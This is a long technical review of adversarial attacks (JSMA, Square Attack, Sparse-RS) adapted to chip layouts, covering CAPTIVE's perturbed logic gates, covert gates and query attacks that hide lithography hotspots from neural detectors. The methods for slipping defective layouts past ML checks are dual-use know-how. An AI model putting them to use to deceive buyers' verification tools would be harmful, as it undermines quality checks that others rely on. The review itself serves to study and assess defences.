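S(i) = (∂F_t/∂xᵢ) · |Σ_{j≠t} ∂Fⱼ/∂xᵢ|

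provided that raising the pixel raises the target's score and lowers the total of the others. Otherwise S(i) is 0. The attack raises the most salient pixels, recalculates the map and repeats until the network predicts the target or the number of changed pixels reaches a limit.

Few single pixels meet both conditions, so Papernot and colleagues score pairs. In their example, one pixel has a derivative of 5 for the target and 0.1 for the other labels combined, and a second has −0.5 and −6. Neither pixel qualifies alone, but the pair does because its derivatives add up to 4.5 and −5.9. On handwritten digits, the attack reached the chosen label 97.1 per cent of the time and changed an average of 4.02 per cent of the 784 pixels, or about 32.

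The attack raises each selected pixel by 1, the full range from black to white, and then removes it from the search. If the original image is binary, the output is too, so rounding doesn't change it. But the changed pixels can be anywhere and don't have to touch each other, so the output can still break a minimum-width rule.

A natural way to enforce a location rule is to remove every forbidden pixel from the set available to the search before it starts. In the four-pixel example, the unrestricted search would pair a with b or c. With a and b removed, it has to choose c and d.

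Shape rules require each candidate to be a whole rectangle instead of a pair of pixels, which would also reduce the computation. A digit image has about 307,000 pairs of pixels, but a layout clip of 2,000 by 2,000 pixels has about 8 trillion. Even for ordinary ImageNet photographs, Modas and colleagues left JSMA out of their comparison because it required too much computation.

### Square Attack: random changes that lower the score

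Square Attack needs no gradients. It is a black-box attack that uses only the classifier's scores, and Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, built it on random search, a technique from 1963. The attack tries to reduce the margin by which the correct label y leads:

L = f_y(x′) − the highest score of any other label

The classifier errs when L is negative. In each iteration, the attack picks a square at random, changes the pixels inside it, clips the result to the norm budget and the valid pixel range, and queries the classifier. It keeps the new image if L has fallen and otherwise goes back to the previous one. It stops at the first success or when the queries run out.

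The squares start large and shrink on a fixed schedule. A square that covers a fraction p of an image w pixels wide has a side of w√p pixels, rounded to a whole number. With 10,000 queries available, Andriushchenko and colleagues halve p after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 iterations. If p starts at 5 per cent on a photograph 224 pixels wide, the side falls from 50 pixels to 35 at the first halving and ends at 3. The large squares make quick progress, and the small ones refine the result.

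The L-infinity version starts by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each colour channel, a stripe either raises all its pixels by the full budget ε or lowers them all by ε. Each new square then sets the pixels inside it to x + ε or x − ε, where x is the pixel's original value, again with one sign per colour channel. Except near black or white, every pixel stays as far from its original value as the budget allows. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose this design because successful L-infinity perturbations usually look like this, and because convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, are sensitive to stripes and solid squares.

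The L2 version is more complicated because the pixels share one budget, so changing one more leaves less for the others. In each step the attack picks two square windows, erases the perturbation in the second and uses the freed budget in the first. If the perturbation has a norm of 1.2 in the first window and 0.5 in the second, erasing the second lets the first grow to √(1.2² + 0.5²) = 1.3. The attack also adds a new pattern to the first window, with one half positive and the other negative, strongest at two centres and fading outwards. Before clipping to the valid pixel range, the total norm stays exactly at ε.

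On ImageNet, the L-infinity version of Square Attack needed 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries on average than the best earlier black-box attack. Since it uses no gradients, it also works on networks that resist other attacks only because their gradients are uninformative. It is now part of AutoAttack, a widely used collection of attacks (*Superpixel Attack*, 2025). Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that random search converges when the function is smooth and the search is unconstrained, but their proof needs an assumption that the L-infinity squares do not directly satisfy.

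### Squares on a chip layout

With an ordinary budget such as ε = 0.05, Square Attack turns black pixels dark grey, and rounding erases the change just as it erases a DeepFool perturbation. Setting ε to 1 keeps every pixel at 0 or 1, but the first step then raises or lowers each pixel by the full range. This replaces the entire original layout with stripes, many of them one nanometre wide.

Starting from the original layout avoids this, but the schedule would still produce squares of the wrong size. On a clip 2,000 nanometres wide, with p again at 5 per cent, the squares' sides shrink from 447 nanometres to 28. Liu and colleagues' assist features had to be exactly 40 nanometres wide and no more than 90 high. The squares would meet these limits only between iterations 6,000 and 8,000, when their sides are 40 nanometres. Even then, they could overlap a forbidden zone, sit too close to another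 feature or cut through one the search had added earlier.

All these faults come from the way the attack generates its proposals. Random search needs only candidates that obey the rules, not a gradient or a continuous set of inputs. A search over assist features could pick a legal height and position at random, add the rectangle to the current layout, run the spacing check and query the detector only if the layout passes. It could also adapt the move from the L2 version by erasing one assist feature and adding another of the same size elsewhere. This keeps the number of added pixels the same and lets the search undo an early mistake.

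In the four-pixel example, this search has only one legal proposal, the pair c and d. If the constant is 2.5, the first query succeeds. If it is 3.2, the score falls to 0.2, so the search keeps the change, but no other legal proposals remain.

The acceptance test could also protect the true label, but this would take more computation, because confirming that the finished layout is still a hotspot requires a lithography simulation. The intermediate layouts don't have to be hotspots, so it would take less computation to simulate only the layouts that fool the detector, and to continue searching if the simulation shows that the defect has gone.

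Zargari and colleagues suggest building the design rules into the attack. They consider Square Attack a good place to start because it did best in their tests.

### Sparse-RS: random search over permitted changes

*Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) adapts random search to rules about which pixels an attacker may change. It tracks the set M of changed pixels and their new values Δ, alters one or both at random, and keeps the result if the loss falls. It restricts the random draws so that every candidate obeys the rules.

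The simplest rule limits the attack to k pixels but lets them take any colour. Each step swaps some pixels in M, the set of pixels being changed, for others, and the number of swaps shrinks over time. Each colour channel of the new pixels is set to 0 or 1. For patches, M is a square that can move around the image. Most steps repaint part of the patch, but every fifth step of an untargeted attack moves it instead, over shorter and shorter distances. For frames, M is a fixed border around the image.

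Croce and colleagues compared Sparse-RS with white-box attacks on two ImageNet networks. The table shows the percentage of images misclassified under each rule, for untargeted attacks with up to 10,000 queries. The figures for 50 free pixels include images that the network got wrong without any attack.

| Permitted change | Best white-box attack, VGG / ResNet | Sparse-RS, VGG / ResNet |
|---|---|---|
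| Any 50 pixels | 87.0 / 81.2 | 98.2 / 95.8 |
| One patch of 20 by 20 pixels | 98.3 / 82.2 | 87.8 / 79.5 |
| A frame 2 pixels wide | 100 / 100 | 90.2 / 94.0 |

When the attacker has to choose 50 pixels out of about 50,000, random search outperforms white-box attacks, even though they use gradients and it does not. Croce and colleagues attribute this to the discrete structure of the choice, which continuous methods handle poorly. Gradients work very well when the location is fixed and only the colours are free, as in a frame. Placing assist features in a layout is much more like choosing pixels than colouring a frame, which is a reason to expect random search to do well there.

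The frame experiments also show how much the proposals matter. Croce and colleagues first used ordinary Square Attack with every square entirely inside the frame. In a frame 2 pixels wide, this limited the squares to 2 by 2 pixels, and the attack succeeded on 77.8 per cent of images for VGG. They then let the squares stick out of the frame and changed only the pixels inside it. With this change and two smaller ones, to the starting pattern and the final colour adjustments, success rose to 90.2 per cent. Both versions obey the same rule, but the second makes larger changes and explores the permitted set much better.

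The experiment most like adding shapes to a layout used Android apps instead of images. Croce and colleagues attacked a malware detector that describes each app by 545,333 features, each either present or absent. To keep the app working, the attacker could only add features, and only from the app's manifest, which left at most 233,727 to choose from. An added feature always has the value 1, so the search only has to decide which features to add. With 80 or 160 additions allowed, the attack reached a very high success rate, and it clearly beat the gradient-estimating attacks when few queries were allowed.

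For linear classifiers with binary features, Croce and colleagues also calculated how long the search takes. Suppose there are d features and the attacker wants k of them, all from among the m most useful. Swapping one feature at a time, the expected number of queries is less than

(d − k) · k · (ln k + 2) / (m − k)

With 150,528 features, 150 changes and m = 10,000, this comes to about 16,000 queries, whereas measuring every feature separately would take about 150,000. The calculation assumes the attacker can combine features freely. Under a spacing rule, each added shape would rule out others nearby, so the bound doesn't apply to layouts.

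Sparse-RS patches already satisfy two of the rules for printed objects, because they stay in one place and have a simple shape. But they use pure red, green and blue at full strength, which may lie outside a printer's range. The search could instead draw colours at random from a list measured on that printer, with no other changes.

An attacker may also want a single patch that works on many pictures. Croce and colleagues optimised patches of 50 by 50 pixels at random positions on batches of 30 images, then pasted them onto new images. The patches produced the chosen label in about 71 to 73 per cent of cases on VGG and 30 per cent on ResNet. Patches computed with gradients succeeded in more than 90 per cent of cases on the network they came from, but in at most 3.3 per cent on the other. SparseFool's perturbations also transferred poorly, fooling other ImageNet networks in 8 to 28 per cent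 of cases. An attacker who has gradients only for a surrogate model therefore loses much of their benefit.

### Variants from 2025

Several papers from 2025 change one part of these loops. *GreedyPixel* changes the proposals by trying pixels one by one, in an order suggested by a surrogate model, and allowing only changes of +ε or −ε. In 1,000 examples from AutoAttack, 70 per cent of the L-infinity changes were already at one of these extremes. Two values per pixel fit a binary image well, but single-pixel changes are the most likely to break a minimum-width rule. *Superpixel Attack* replaces the squares with areas derived from the image. In a layout, these areas might well match the wires and the gaps between them, and changing one would alter the circuit.

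Other work deals with limits that have no simple projection. *Adversarial Attacks in Weight-Space Classifiers* (2025) studies classifiers that read a compact encoding of a signal such as an image. The attacker changes the encoding, but the limit applies to the decoded signal. After every gradient step, the attack penalises any violation and steers the next step away from the direction that changes the signal most. It enforces the limit strictly only at the end, by clipping. *Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories* uses a diffusion model, a type of generative network, as a learned substitute for the projection. In both approaches, as in SparseFool, the final correction may remove the part of the change that fooled the classifier.

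The standard method for finding one perturbation to apply to many inputs runs DeepFool on one input after another and adds up the steps. Nishad and colleagues point out that this method enforces no rules on the features. They say that replacing DeepFool with Simonetto and colleagues' evolutionary search would add the rules but take too much computation. This was one reason Nishad and colleagues developed their own method.

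*Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (2025) describes a perturbation by the side length and position of each square instead of by pixel values. A minimum width then becomes a lower limit on each square's side length, and no stray pixels can appear. But consensus-based optimisation moves a group of candidates towards their weighted average, and the average of two legal placements can be illegal.

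## Generating freely and then repairing the result

Another approach is to generate an adversarial example without enforcing the rules, then repair it. CAPTIVE does this when it adds small shapes to logic gates to mislead a thief's classifier. Zargari and colleagues described the method in a 2021 preprint and a December 2023 journal article, with the same results in both.

### The gates and the recogniser

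Zargari and colleagues took GDSII files for a 45-nanometre process and drew the layers of each gate as black-and-white images of 258 by 1,049 pixels. They had 889 images of 11 types of gate, including NAND, NOR and XOR, and used 700 for training and 189 for testing.

They used three standard image operations to imitate the uneven edges of fabricated silicon. Erosion removes pixels from the boundary of a shape, dilation adds them, and closing fills small holes. They eroded one copy of each image, dilated and closed another, and combined the two.

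Their recogniser, RecoG-Net, is a small convolutional network with four convolutional layers followed by two fully connected layers, which produce one score for each type of gate. The first fully connected layer has about 47 million weights, which is a lot for 700 training images. Averaged over ten runs with reshuffled data, RecoG-Net identified 99 per cent of the test gates from the contact layer alone, 99 per cent from metal 1 alone, 78 per cent from the poly layer, and 100 per cent from an image of all the layers together. Zargari and colleagues then perturbed the contact layer and metal 1 in separate experiments.

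This task is easier than the thief's actual job because every image contains exactly one gate, already cropped, with none of the dust, residue or uneven brightness of real microscope images. Zargari and colleagues acknowledge that the simple data helps their method.

### Turning noise into squares

The repair uses a length called λ, the unit in which some design rules express every width and gap. By convention it is half the smallest feature of the process, so the same rules can serve several processes. The whole procedure is a loop:

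1. Run DeepFool, JSMA or Square Attack on the image, ignoring the design rules.
2. Slide a square window, with a size based on λ, across the result and compare it with the original.
3. Wherever the attack changed more than half of the pixels in the window, fill the whole window. Drop all other changes.
4. Reject any square that lies less than 2λ from an existing shape.
5. Test the repaired images on RecoG-Net. If it still recognises most of the gates, change the attack's settings and start again.

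For example, in the four-pixel classifier with the score 2.5 − 3a − 2b − 2c − d, the only legal change was to switch on c and d together. DeepFool changes all four pixels slightly, and rounding erases the changes. With a window two pixels wide, the repair instead registers a change in every window, rejects the windows that touch the forbidden pixels a and b, and fills c and d, which flips the label.

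JSMA does worse. It switches on a and either b or c. The repair rejects the pair a and b, and switching on a and c changes no more than half of the pixels in any window. In both cases the repair returns the original image, even though a legal adversarial example exists.

DeepFool's gradients contributed little to its success in this example, because any perturbation that touched all four pixels would have led to the same repaired image. The same problem could arise with real gates. DeepFool usually changes nearly every pixel a little, so if the repair counted even the smallest change, it would fill all the open space with squares regardless of what the attack had calculated. Zargari and colleagues presumably set a minimum change, but they don't say what it was.

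The repair also limits which kinds of change survive. The clearance rule rejects every square that touches or is close to an existing shape, so removing part of a wire or shifting its edge is ruled out. Only new, detached squares in open space remain. The attack does not account for this limit when it chooses its changes, and the loop can only respond by trying other settings.

### Accuracy before and after the repair

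In the first experiment, the designer knows the thief's network exactly, because Zargari and colleagues both crafted and tested the perturbations on RecoG-Net. The table gives the percentage of gates RecoG-Net still identified, so lower figures are better for the designer.

| Layer | Attack | No perturbation | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metal 1 | JSMA | 99.8 | 57.5 | 63.0 |
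| Metal 1 | DeepFool | 99.8 | 50.1 | 62.7 |
| Metal 1 | Square Attack | 99.8 | 32.7 | 38.9 |
| Contact | JSMA | 100 | 51.0 | 72.4 |
| Contact | DeepFool | 100 | 62.5 | 67.7 |
| Contact | Square Attack | 100 | 31.9 | 46.0 |

The repair weakened every attack by 5 to 21 percentage points. Square Attack was the most effective on both layers, before and after the repair. Even so, 38.9 per cent accuracy is about four times what random guessing among 11 equally common gates would achieve.

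Before the repair, RecoG-Net still identified at least half of the gates. This is surprising because DeepFool normally runs until the label changes, so with full access to the network it should fool RecoG-Net on nearly every image. One possible reason is that converting the images back to black and white erased many of the small changes, but Zargari and colleagues don't discuss this.

Their settings for Square Attack are also hard to interpret. They allowed 500 iterations with ε = 0.1 and gave the norm as 0, which matches neither the L-infinity nor the L2 version of the attack. They tried many settings for each attack and reported the best result, apparently on the same test images, which would make all the attacks look somewhat stronger than they are.

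### When the designer has the wrong network

A designer will rarely know what network the thief will use, so Zargari and colleagues ran two more tests with mismatched networks. In the first, they crafted the perturbations on RecoG-Net and tested them on many other networks. They report results for the networks that the perturbations fooled most (network A) and least (network B). In the second, they crafted perturbations on several networks similar to RecoG-Net and tested them on RecoG-Net. They report results for one of those similar networks. Each cell with an arrow shows accuracy before and after the repair.

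| Crafted on | Tested on | Layer | No perturbation | JSMA | DeepFool | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RecoG-Net | A | Metal 1 | 99.9 | 64 → 70.5 | 52.4 → 57.1 | 27 → 34.2 |
| RecoG-Net | A | Contact | 99.4 | 51 → 67 | 60 → 67.4 | 24.5 → 29.6 |
| RecoG-Net | B | Metal 1 | 99.4 | 79 → 81.4 | 54 → 62.4 | 39.4 → 43 |
| RecoG-Net | B | Contact | 100 | 67.4 → 84.5 | 68 → 75.4 | 30 → 36.4 |
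| Similar network | RecoG-Net | Metal 1 | 99.7 | 59.2 → 78.3 | 67.4 → 76.9 | 51 → 59.4 |
| Similar network | RecoG-Net | Contact | 99.2 | 67 → 96.2 | 44.1 → 75.5 | 35.6 → 71.8 |

In the journal article's abstract, accuracy falls from 100 per cent to about 30. The 30 per cent figure is for Square Attack on the contact layer of network A, which was chosen because it did worst. RecoG-Net's accuracy never fell below 38.9 per cent after the repair.

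The last row shows how much the repair can weaken an attack. JSMA had cut RecoG-Net's accuracy on the contact layer to 67 per cent, but after the repair accuracy was 96.2 per cent, only 3 points below its level on untouched gates. Square Attack lost even more of its effect, with accuracy rising from 35.6 to 71.8 per cent. A designer who looked only at the unrepaired images would have greatly overestimated the protection.

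Square Attack's contact-layer squares were crafted on RecoG-Net, but after repair they worked better on two other networks. RecoG-Net correctly identified 46 per cent of the altered gates, network B 36.4 per cent and network A 29.6 per cent. Perturbations usually work best on the network they were crafted on. Perhaps these squares exploit no particular weakness of RecoG-Net, and extra squares confuse any network that has seen only clean gates. Adding the same number of legal squares at random would test this, but Zargari and colleagues report no such control, so it is unclear how much of the effect, if any, comes from adversarial optimisation.

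Zargari and colleagues do not explain Square Attack's lead. Two explanations seem plausible, both inferred from their figures. The first is that Square Attack changes whole blocks of pixels, so its changes are more likely to fill most of a window. The tables give this some support. After the repair, Square Attack kept the largest share of its original drop in accuracy, or tied for the largest, in seven of the eight combinations of network and layer. The exception is the contact layer in the matched test, where DeepFool kept more.

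Second, Square Attack was already well ahead before the repair, usually by more than 10 points, so surviving the repair can't fully explain its lead. Convolutional networks are sensitive to solid squares, and DeepFool's faint changes may have been poorly suited to black-and-white images.

### Whether the squares are legal

Zargari and colleagues argue that their squares meet the design rules because the repair gives them the right size and spacing. They do not report running a DRC tool. Their argument is weak because the repair enforces only those two rules, and a foundry has many more.

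Even the spacing rule is uncertain. If λ is half of 45 nanometres, a clearance of 2λ is 45 nanometres. North Carolina State University's *FreePDK45*, a free 45-nanometre design kit, requires 65 nanometres between shapes on metal 1 and 75 between contacts. The oldest version of the University of Southampton's *SCMOS Layout Rules* allows a gap of 2λ on metal 1, but the two versions for smaller features require 3λ. Zargari and colleagues name neither their design kit nor their value of λ, so their squares may have had more than 45 nanometres of clearance. They also apply the clearance to "existing" shapes, and it is unclear whether that includes squares the repair has just added.

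A detached square on metal 1 may also be too small. NCSU lists no minimum area for that layer, but real foundries usually set one. IHP, a German research institute with its own chip process, requires at least 0.09 square micrometres of metal in its *Extra DRC rules*, so a lone square would need sides of at least 0.3 micrometres. SkyWater has a rule against unconnected metal, but it exempts standard cells, where CAPTIVE would put its squares.

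The contact layer is more of a problem because IHP requires every contact to lie within a transistor's active area or its polysilicon gate layer, and to have metal 1 over it. A contact in the open space between shapes would break both rules. To make it legal, the designer would have to place it over polysilicon or active silicon and perhaps add metal above. That would change the image of another layer and could create a new electrical connection. The contact-layer results therefore probably include many squares that no foundry would accept.

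Zargari and colleagues leave the layout-versus-schematic (LVS) check, which tests whether the layout still matches the intended circuit, for future work. Detached metal squares would probably pass because they touch no wire, but extra contacts are much more likely to fail. Even if the squares pass, they could add capacitance to neighbouring wires and slow the gate down, which LVS does not measure.

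Nobody made a chip, and the erosion and dilation used to imitate fabrication may not have affected the squares. One illustration shows squares added to an image after those steps. Those squares would have kept their sharp corners, whereas lithography heavily rounds small isolated squares and may fail to print some of them.

### A thief who looks again

*SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026) reviews 187 papers on hardware reverse engineering and describes a more flexible opponent than RecoG-Net. Chips differ so much in appearance that a model trained on one does poorly on another, so reverse engineers have to keep retuning or retraining their tools. If they don't know the manufacturing process, they can extract a library of standard cells by looking for repeating patterns in the chip's images. They also correct the output by hand, which Karadağ and colleagues consider unavoidable in practice.

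All of this helps a thief against CAPTIVE. Zargari and colleagues trained every recogniser only on clean gates, yet they say the added shapes do not stop a person from recognising a gate. A thief could therefore label a few perturbed gates by eye and retrain a recogniser on them. If every copy of a gate carried the same squares, correcting the label on one copy would correct it on all of them.

Zargari and colleagues propose storing perturbed gates in the cell library alongside normal ones and choosing between them at random. This would avoid a separate step in the design process and make the chip less predictable. But a library has a limited number of versions of each gate, and a thief needs to learn each version only once.

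The squares may have little effect on some recognition methods. Karadağ and colleagues describe tools that find the individual transistors, trace how they connect, and work out each gate's function from the connections. A square of metal that touches nothing doesn't change those connections. Other tools compare each image with stored templates, and an extra square might still disrupt the match.

The thief can also choose which layer to use. RecoG-Net identified 99 per cent of gates from the contact layer alone, so if the designer perturbs only metal 1, the thief can easily use the contact layer instead. The designer would have to perturb every useful layer in the same gate, and Zargari and colleagues did not test any combination of layers.

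The design rules help the designer in one respect. Reverse engineers often use these rules to clean up their images, flagging vias of the wrong size, wires of the wrong width or shapes that are too close together. Such a filter would catch raw adversarial noise but let through squares that obeyed the rules, because they look like something a designer might have drawn.

### Covert gates: hiding the function instead

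*Covert Gates* (Shakya, Shen and colleagues, 2019) describes an older defence that removes the information from the image. It uses gates that look normal under a scanning electron microscope but have one or more inputs that do nothing.

A NOR gate with two inputs, A and B, gives 1 only if both are 0. Each input controls two transistors, one in the path to the supply voltage and one in the path to ground. In a covert gate, B's transistor in the supply path always conducts and the one in the ground path never does, so the gate inverts A regardless of B. The thief sees a NOR gate and records a meaningless connection to B.

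The foundry makes a transistor that always conducts by heavily doping a very thin layer of its channel in the same way as the regions on either side. It makes one that never conducts by putting a thin insulating film inside the contacts, which then look real but carry no current. Shakya and colleagues estimate that this takes three extra masks. An inverter disguised as a two-input gate occupies up to 1.67 times the area of a plain inverter.

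They fabricated test structures, photographed them at beam energies from 800 to 15,000 electronvolts, and saw no difference between normal and doctored transistors or between real and dummy contacts. However, their dummy contacts were simplified. *Obfuscating the Interconnects* (2020) also objects that dummy contacts collect much less charge than real ones under the electron beam, so a microscope set up to detect charge might expose them, though nobody had yet demonstrated this.

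Farheen, Botero and colleagues (2021) tested that possibility in *Proof of Reverse Engineering Barrier*. They fabricated real and dummy contacts with more realistic connections to silicon and metal. The dummies differed only in having a 17-nanometre insulating layer. Across a range of beam energies and exposure times, the brightness of the dummies overlapped heavily with that of the real contacts they imitated, and machine learning did not reliably separate them. One kind of real contact did stand out, because it had much less attached material to absorb charge. The result answers the objection fairly well for these prototypes, but the inventors of covert gates helped run the test, and it did not involve complete working chips.

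The more recent *Designing with Deception* (Fan, Koblah and Forte, 2025) uses covert gates to make a whole circuit look like a different one. A generative network blends the real circuit's structure with a decoy's, and covert gates then restore the real function. Every resulting circuit passed formal verification, a mathematical check that it computes the same function as the original. CAPTIVE has no equivalent verification result. The disguise increased circuit area by 8 to 40 per cent.

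Fan and colleagues tested the disguise on a graph neural network that classifies the gates in a recovered circuit by the circuit they belong to. They used the F1 score, which combines how many gates of a given type the network finds with how often it is right, and has a maximum of 1. The network scored 0.51 to 0.59 on undisguised circuits and 0.27 to 0.54 for the true circuit on disguised ones. Guessing would give 0.125, so the disguise was far from complete. In two of the four groups of circuits, inserting covert gates at random over the same area hid the true circuit at least as well. These scores aren't comparable with CAPTIVE's accuracies, because this network works on the recovered circuit diagram rather than on an image.

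A thief with a working copy of the chip can also use a program called a SAT solver to search for inputs on which the possible versions of the circuit disagree. The thief applies those inputs to the real chip and rules out every version whose output doesn't match. In Fan and colleagues' tests on small circuits, the solver ran out of time or memory in four of eight runs and succeeded in the other four, taking between three minutes and three hours. Larger circuits should be harder, since the thief must suspect every ordinary-looking gate of the right type.

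*Scalable IP Mimicry* (2025) reports that no published work has reverse engineered covert gates. This is weaker evidence of their resistance than it sounds, because few outside groups seem to have attacked them.

A designer's choice between CAPTIVE and covert gates depends partly on cost. CAPTIVE only adds shapes to a layout file, so any foundry could in principle make the chip, whereas covert gates need a foundry willing to change its process. But retraining could undo CAPTIVE's protection, because the real gate is still visible among the added squares. If a covert gate really does look identical to an ordinary one, more training images will not help a thief tell them apart.

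## Searching only among permitted shapes

CAPTIVE computes a perturbation and then makes it legal, which weakens its effect. Two attacks on hotspot detectors avoid this by considering only legal changes to the layout.

Liu and colleagues described the earlier attack in their 2019 preprint. The journal version, Liu, Yang and colleagues' *Adversarial Perturbation Attacks on ML-based CAD* (2020), reports the same main results but concludes that adversarial perturbations should be a concern, whereas the preprint calls them "not necessarily a showstopper" if designers take precautions.

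### The two detectors

Public hotspot datasets lack the design rules and simulation settings needed to check an attack, so Liu and colleagues generated 10,403 layout clips. They placed vias at random where wires on two metal layers cross, removed any that broke the rules, and used commercial software to add assist features and simulate the printing. They trained two networks, A with 9 layers and B with 15, on 8,000 of the clips and kept the other 2,403, including 841 hotspots, for testing.

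Neither network is a good detector, even before any attack. Both raised false alarms on 28 per cent of the sound clips, and fewer than six in ten of network A's warnings on the test set were correct. Network A caught 71 per cent of the hotspots and network B 72 per cent, so a dishonest vendor could get more than a quarter of them past either network without changing anything. The attacks target only the hotspots that the network catches.

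### Computing gradients through the frequency transform

Liu and colleagues made the frequency transform the first layer of each network because the design rules apply to shapes, not to coefficients.

For a block of 100 by 100 pixels, the coefficient for the frequencies k₁ and k₂ is

D(k₁, k₂) = Σ I(n₁, n₂) · cos[π(n₁ + ½)k₁/100] · cos[π(n₂ + ½)k₂/100]

where I(n₁, n₂) is the value of a pixel and the sum covers the whole block. If both frequencies are 0, all the cosines equal 1 and the coefficient is simply the number of filled pixels. Adding a 40 nm square inside the block raises it by 1,600.

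Each coefficient is a weighted sum of pixels with fixed weights, which is what a filter in a convolutional network computes. The new first layer has one filter of 100 by 100 pixels for each coefficient, and the filters move 100 pixels at a time so the blocks don't overlap. The network's predictions stay the same, but an attacker can now calculate how the hotspot score changes with each pixel of the layout.

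### Adding one assist feature at a time

Let P be the probability that the network assigns to "hotspot". The attack minimises 2P², which amounts to minimising P, and it stops when P is 0.5 or less. It builds up the perturbation one rectangle at a time:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss for every pixel.
2. Go through all six rectangle sizes at every position on a 40 nm grid, and discard any placement that breaks the spacing or forbidden-zone rule.
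3. Add up the gradients inside each remaining rectangle, and shortlist the 180 with the most negative sums.
4. Insert each of the 180 in turn into a copy of the layout and query the network.
5. Keep the one that gives the lowest P. If the network still reports a hotspot, start again from the new layout, up to a limit of 20 insertions.

The grid has about 40 positions in each direction and there are six sizes, so without the rules there would be up to 9,600 possible placements. Roughly 1,600 of these are legal.

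Suppose a rectangle fades in as its pixel value t rises from 0 to 1. By the chain rule, the sum in step 3 of the gradients inside the rectangle is the slope of the loss with respect to t at t = 0. It measures the effect of a very faint rectangle, but rectangles in the layout must be solid (t = 1).

The two effects can differ a lot because neural networks contain units that output zero below some threshold. Suppose one rectangle contributes max(0, 0.1 − 0.5t) to the hotspot score. The slope starts at −0.5, but the contribution reaches zero at t = 0.2, so the solid rectangle lowers the score by only 0.1. Another rectangle with a constant slope of −0.2 lowers it by 0.2. The first rectangle ranks higher by gradient sum, even though the second lowers the score twice as much. This is why Liu and colleagues use the gradient only to draw up the shortlist, then use queries to choose from it.

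The black-box version has no gradient, so it skips the shortlist and queries the network about every legal rectangle. To rank the rectangles, it needs the hotspot probability as well as the label. It also computes the frequency coefficients itself before each query, so the attacker has to know how the detector prepares its input.

### Success rates and costs

Liu and colleagues ran the white-box attack on 500 test hotspots that the network had detected, and the much slower black-box attack on 150. The success rate is the share of these hotspots that the network no longer reported after the attack. Later simulations showed that the added shapes had repaired some of the layouts counted as successes.

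| | White-box, A | White-box, B | Black-box, A | Black-box, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 99.7% | 85.5% | 99.7% | 93.3% |
| Average shapes added | 5.3 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 7.3 |
| Average area added | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| Seconds per clip, on average | 8.6 | 45.1 | 350.5 | 677.3 |

The percentages don't quite fit the sample sizes, though the discrepancies are too small to matter. The article gives 498 successes for the white-box attack on network A, which is 99.6 per cent of 500, and no whole number out of 150 gives 99.7 per cent.

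The black-box attack had less information than the white-box attack, but it did at least as well and added fewer shapes. This is because it considers every legal rectangle, while the white-box attack considers only a shortlist of 180, which sometimes omits the best one. If the shortlist included every legal rectangle, the two attacks would be the same.

The gradient saves time. The white-box attack makes 181 queries per added shape, including one to obtain the gradient, while the black-box attack makes about 1,600. Fooling network A takes roughly 1,000 queries per layout with the white-box attack and 6,500 with the black-box attack. Liu and colleagues describe the black-box attack as 10 times slower, but by their timings it was 41 times slower on network A and 15 times slower on network B. Even so, a vendor with a few hundred hotspots to hide could run the black-box attack on one desktop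 computer in a day or two.

They also write that trying every rectangle guarantees the highest possible success rate on their grid, but this is true only if the attacker may add a single shape. With more shapes, the attack is greedy. It adds the best next rectangle and never reconsiders it, so it can miss a pair that works well only in combination. With 1,600 rectangles there are about 270 billion sets of four, far too many to query.

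The successful attacks often needed very few shapes. A single rectangle was enough in about 18 per cent of the black-box successes on network A and 11 per cent of those on network B. Half of the successful layouts needed at most three shapes for network A and six for network B.

Selling a bad block of layout is harder than hiding a single hotspot. Suppose the block contains ten hotspots that network B would catch, and the white-box attack works on each independently with the probability in the table. The attack would hide all ten only 21 per cent of the time. But the vendor would know which ones remained and could fix those properly. Network B would also flag many of the block's hotspot-free clips by mistake, so a block with no warnings might look suspicious unless the vendor had removed the false alarms too.

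### Whether a better detector would resist

The two networks have low accuracy, but Liu and colleagues have some evidence that the attack also works on better detectors. They trained another network on a public dataset from a 2012 contest, where it caught 92.7 per cent of hotspots and correctly passed 98.5 per cent of sound clips. The black-box attack still hid 127 of the 164 hotspots they tried it on, or 77.4 per cent, with an average of 4.5 added shapes.

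This experiment followed different rules. The added shapes were squares, rectangles, zigzags and T-shapes, copied from the dataset and meant to appear on the chip. They covered 2.1 per cent of the clip, at least four times as much as the assist features did. The contest organisers hadn't released the design rules, so Liu and colleagues inferred a few from the layouts. They also lacked the simulation settings, so they couldn't confirm that the clips were still hotspots. Given this result, high accuracy alone is unlikely to protect a detector, but the result is weaker evidence of a working attack.

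Keeping more detail seems to have made network A easier to fool, so discarded detail probably doesn't explain the detectors' vulnerability. Network A keeps only 32 of the 10,000 coefficients in each block. Liu and colleagues trained a version that keeps 160, and the white-box attack succeeded on every layout and needed only 2.9 shapes on average.

Network B resisted adversarial examples better than network A, with almost the same accuracy. Liu and colleagues suggest that the deeper network may have learned more about what makes a hotspot, but this is a guess because there are only two networks to compare.

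The attacks also depended heavily on the particular network. None of the layouts that fooled network A fooled network B, and only 10.5 per cent fooled a third network with 13 layers. All three had learned from similar data and were about equally accurate. A vendor who has to rely on a surrogate model because they can neither inspect nor query the buyer's detector would probably seldom fool it.

### The group gradient method

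Yang and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the earlier attack, object that a rectangle with a good gradient sum may contain many pixels that push the score the wrong way, and that the attack can add assist features but not remove them. Their group gradient method chooses among whole shapes and can also remove existing assist features.

The method first lists about 100 candidate changes. Every existing assist feature is a candidate for removal. The algorithm then scans the clip at regular steps, proposes a rectangle of random size at each one, and accepts it if it passes the design rules. It adds each accepted rectangle to a working copy of the layout, so later rectangles must be far enough from both the original shapes and the rectangles already accepted.

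Each candidate i is an image Xᵢ that is zero except inside one rectangle, where it is +1 for an insertion and −1 for a removal. A variable αᵢ is 1 if the attacker makes that change and 0 if not. Let X be the original layout and f the network's score, which is positive for a hotspot. The problem is then

minimise ‖Σ αᵢXᵢ‖² subject to f(X + Σ αᵢXᵢ) < 0, αᵢ + αⱼ ≤ 1 for every conflicting pair, and αᵢ ∈ {0, 1}

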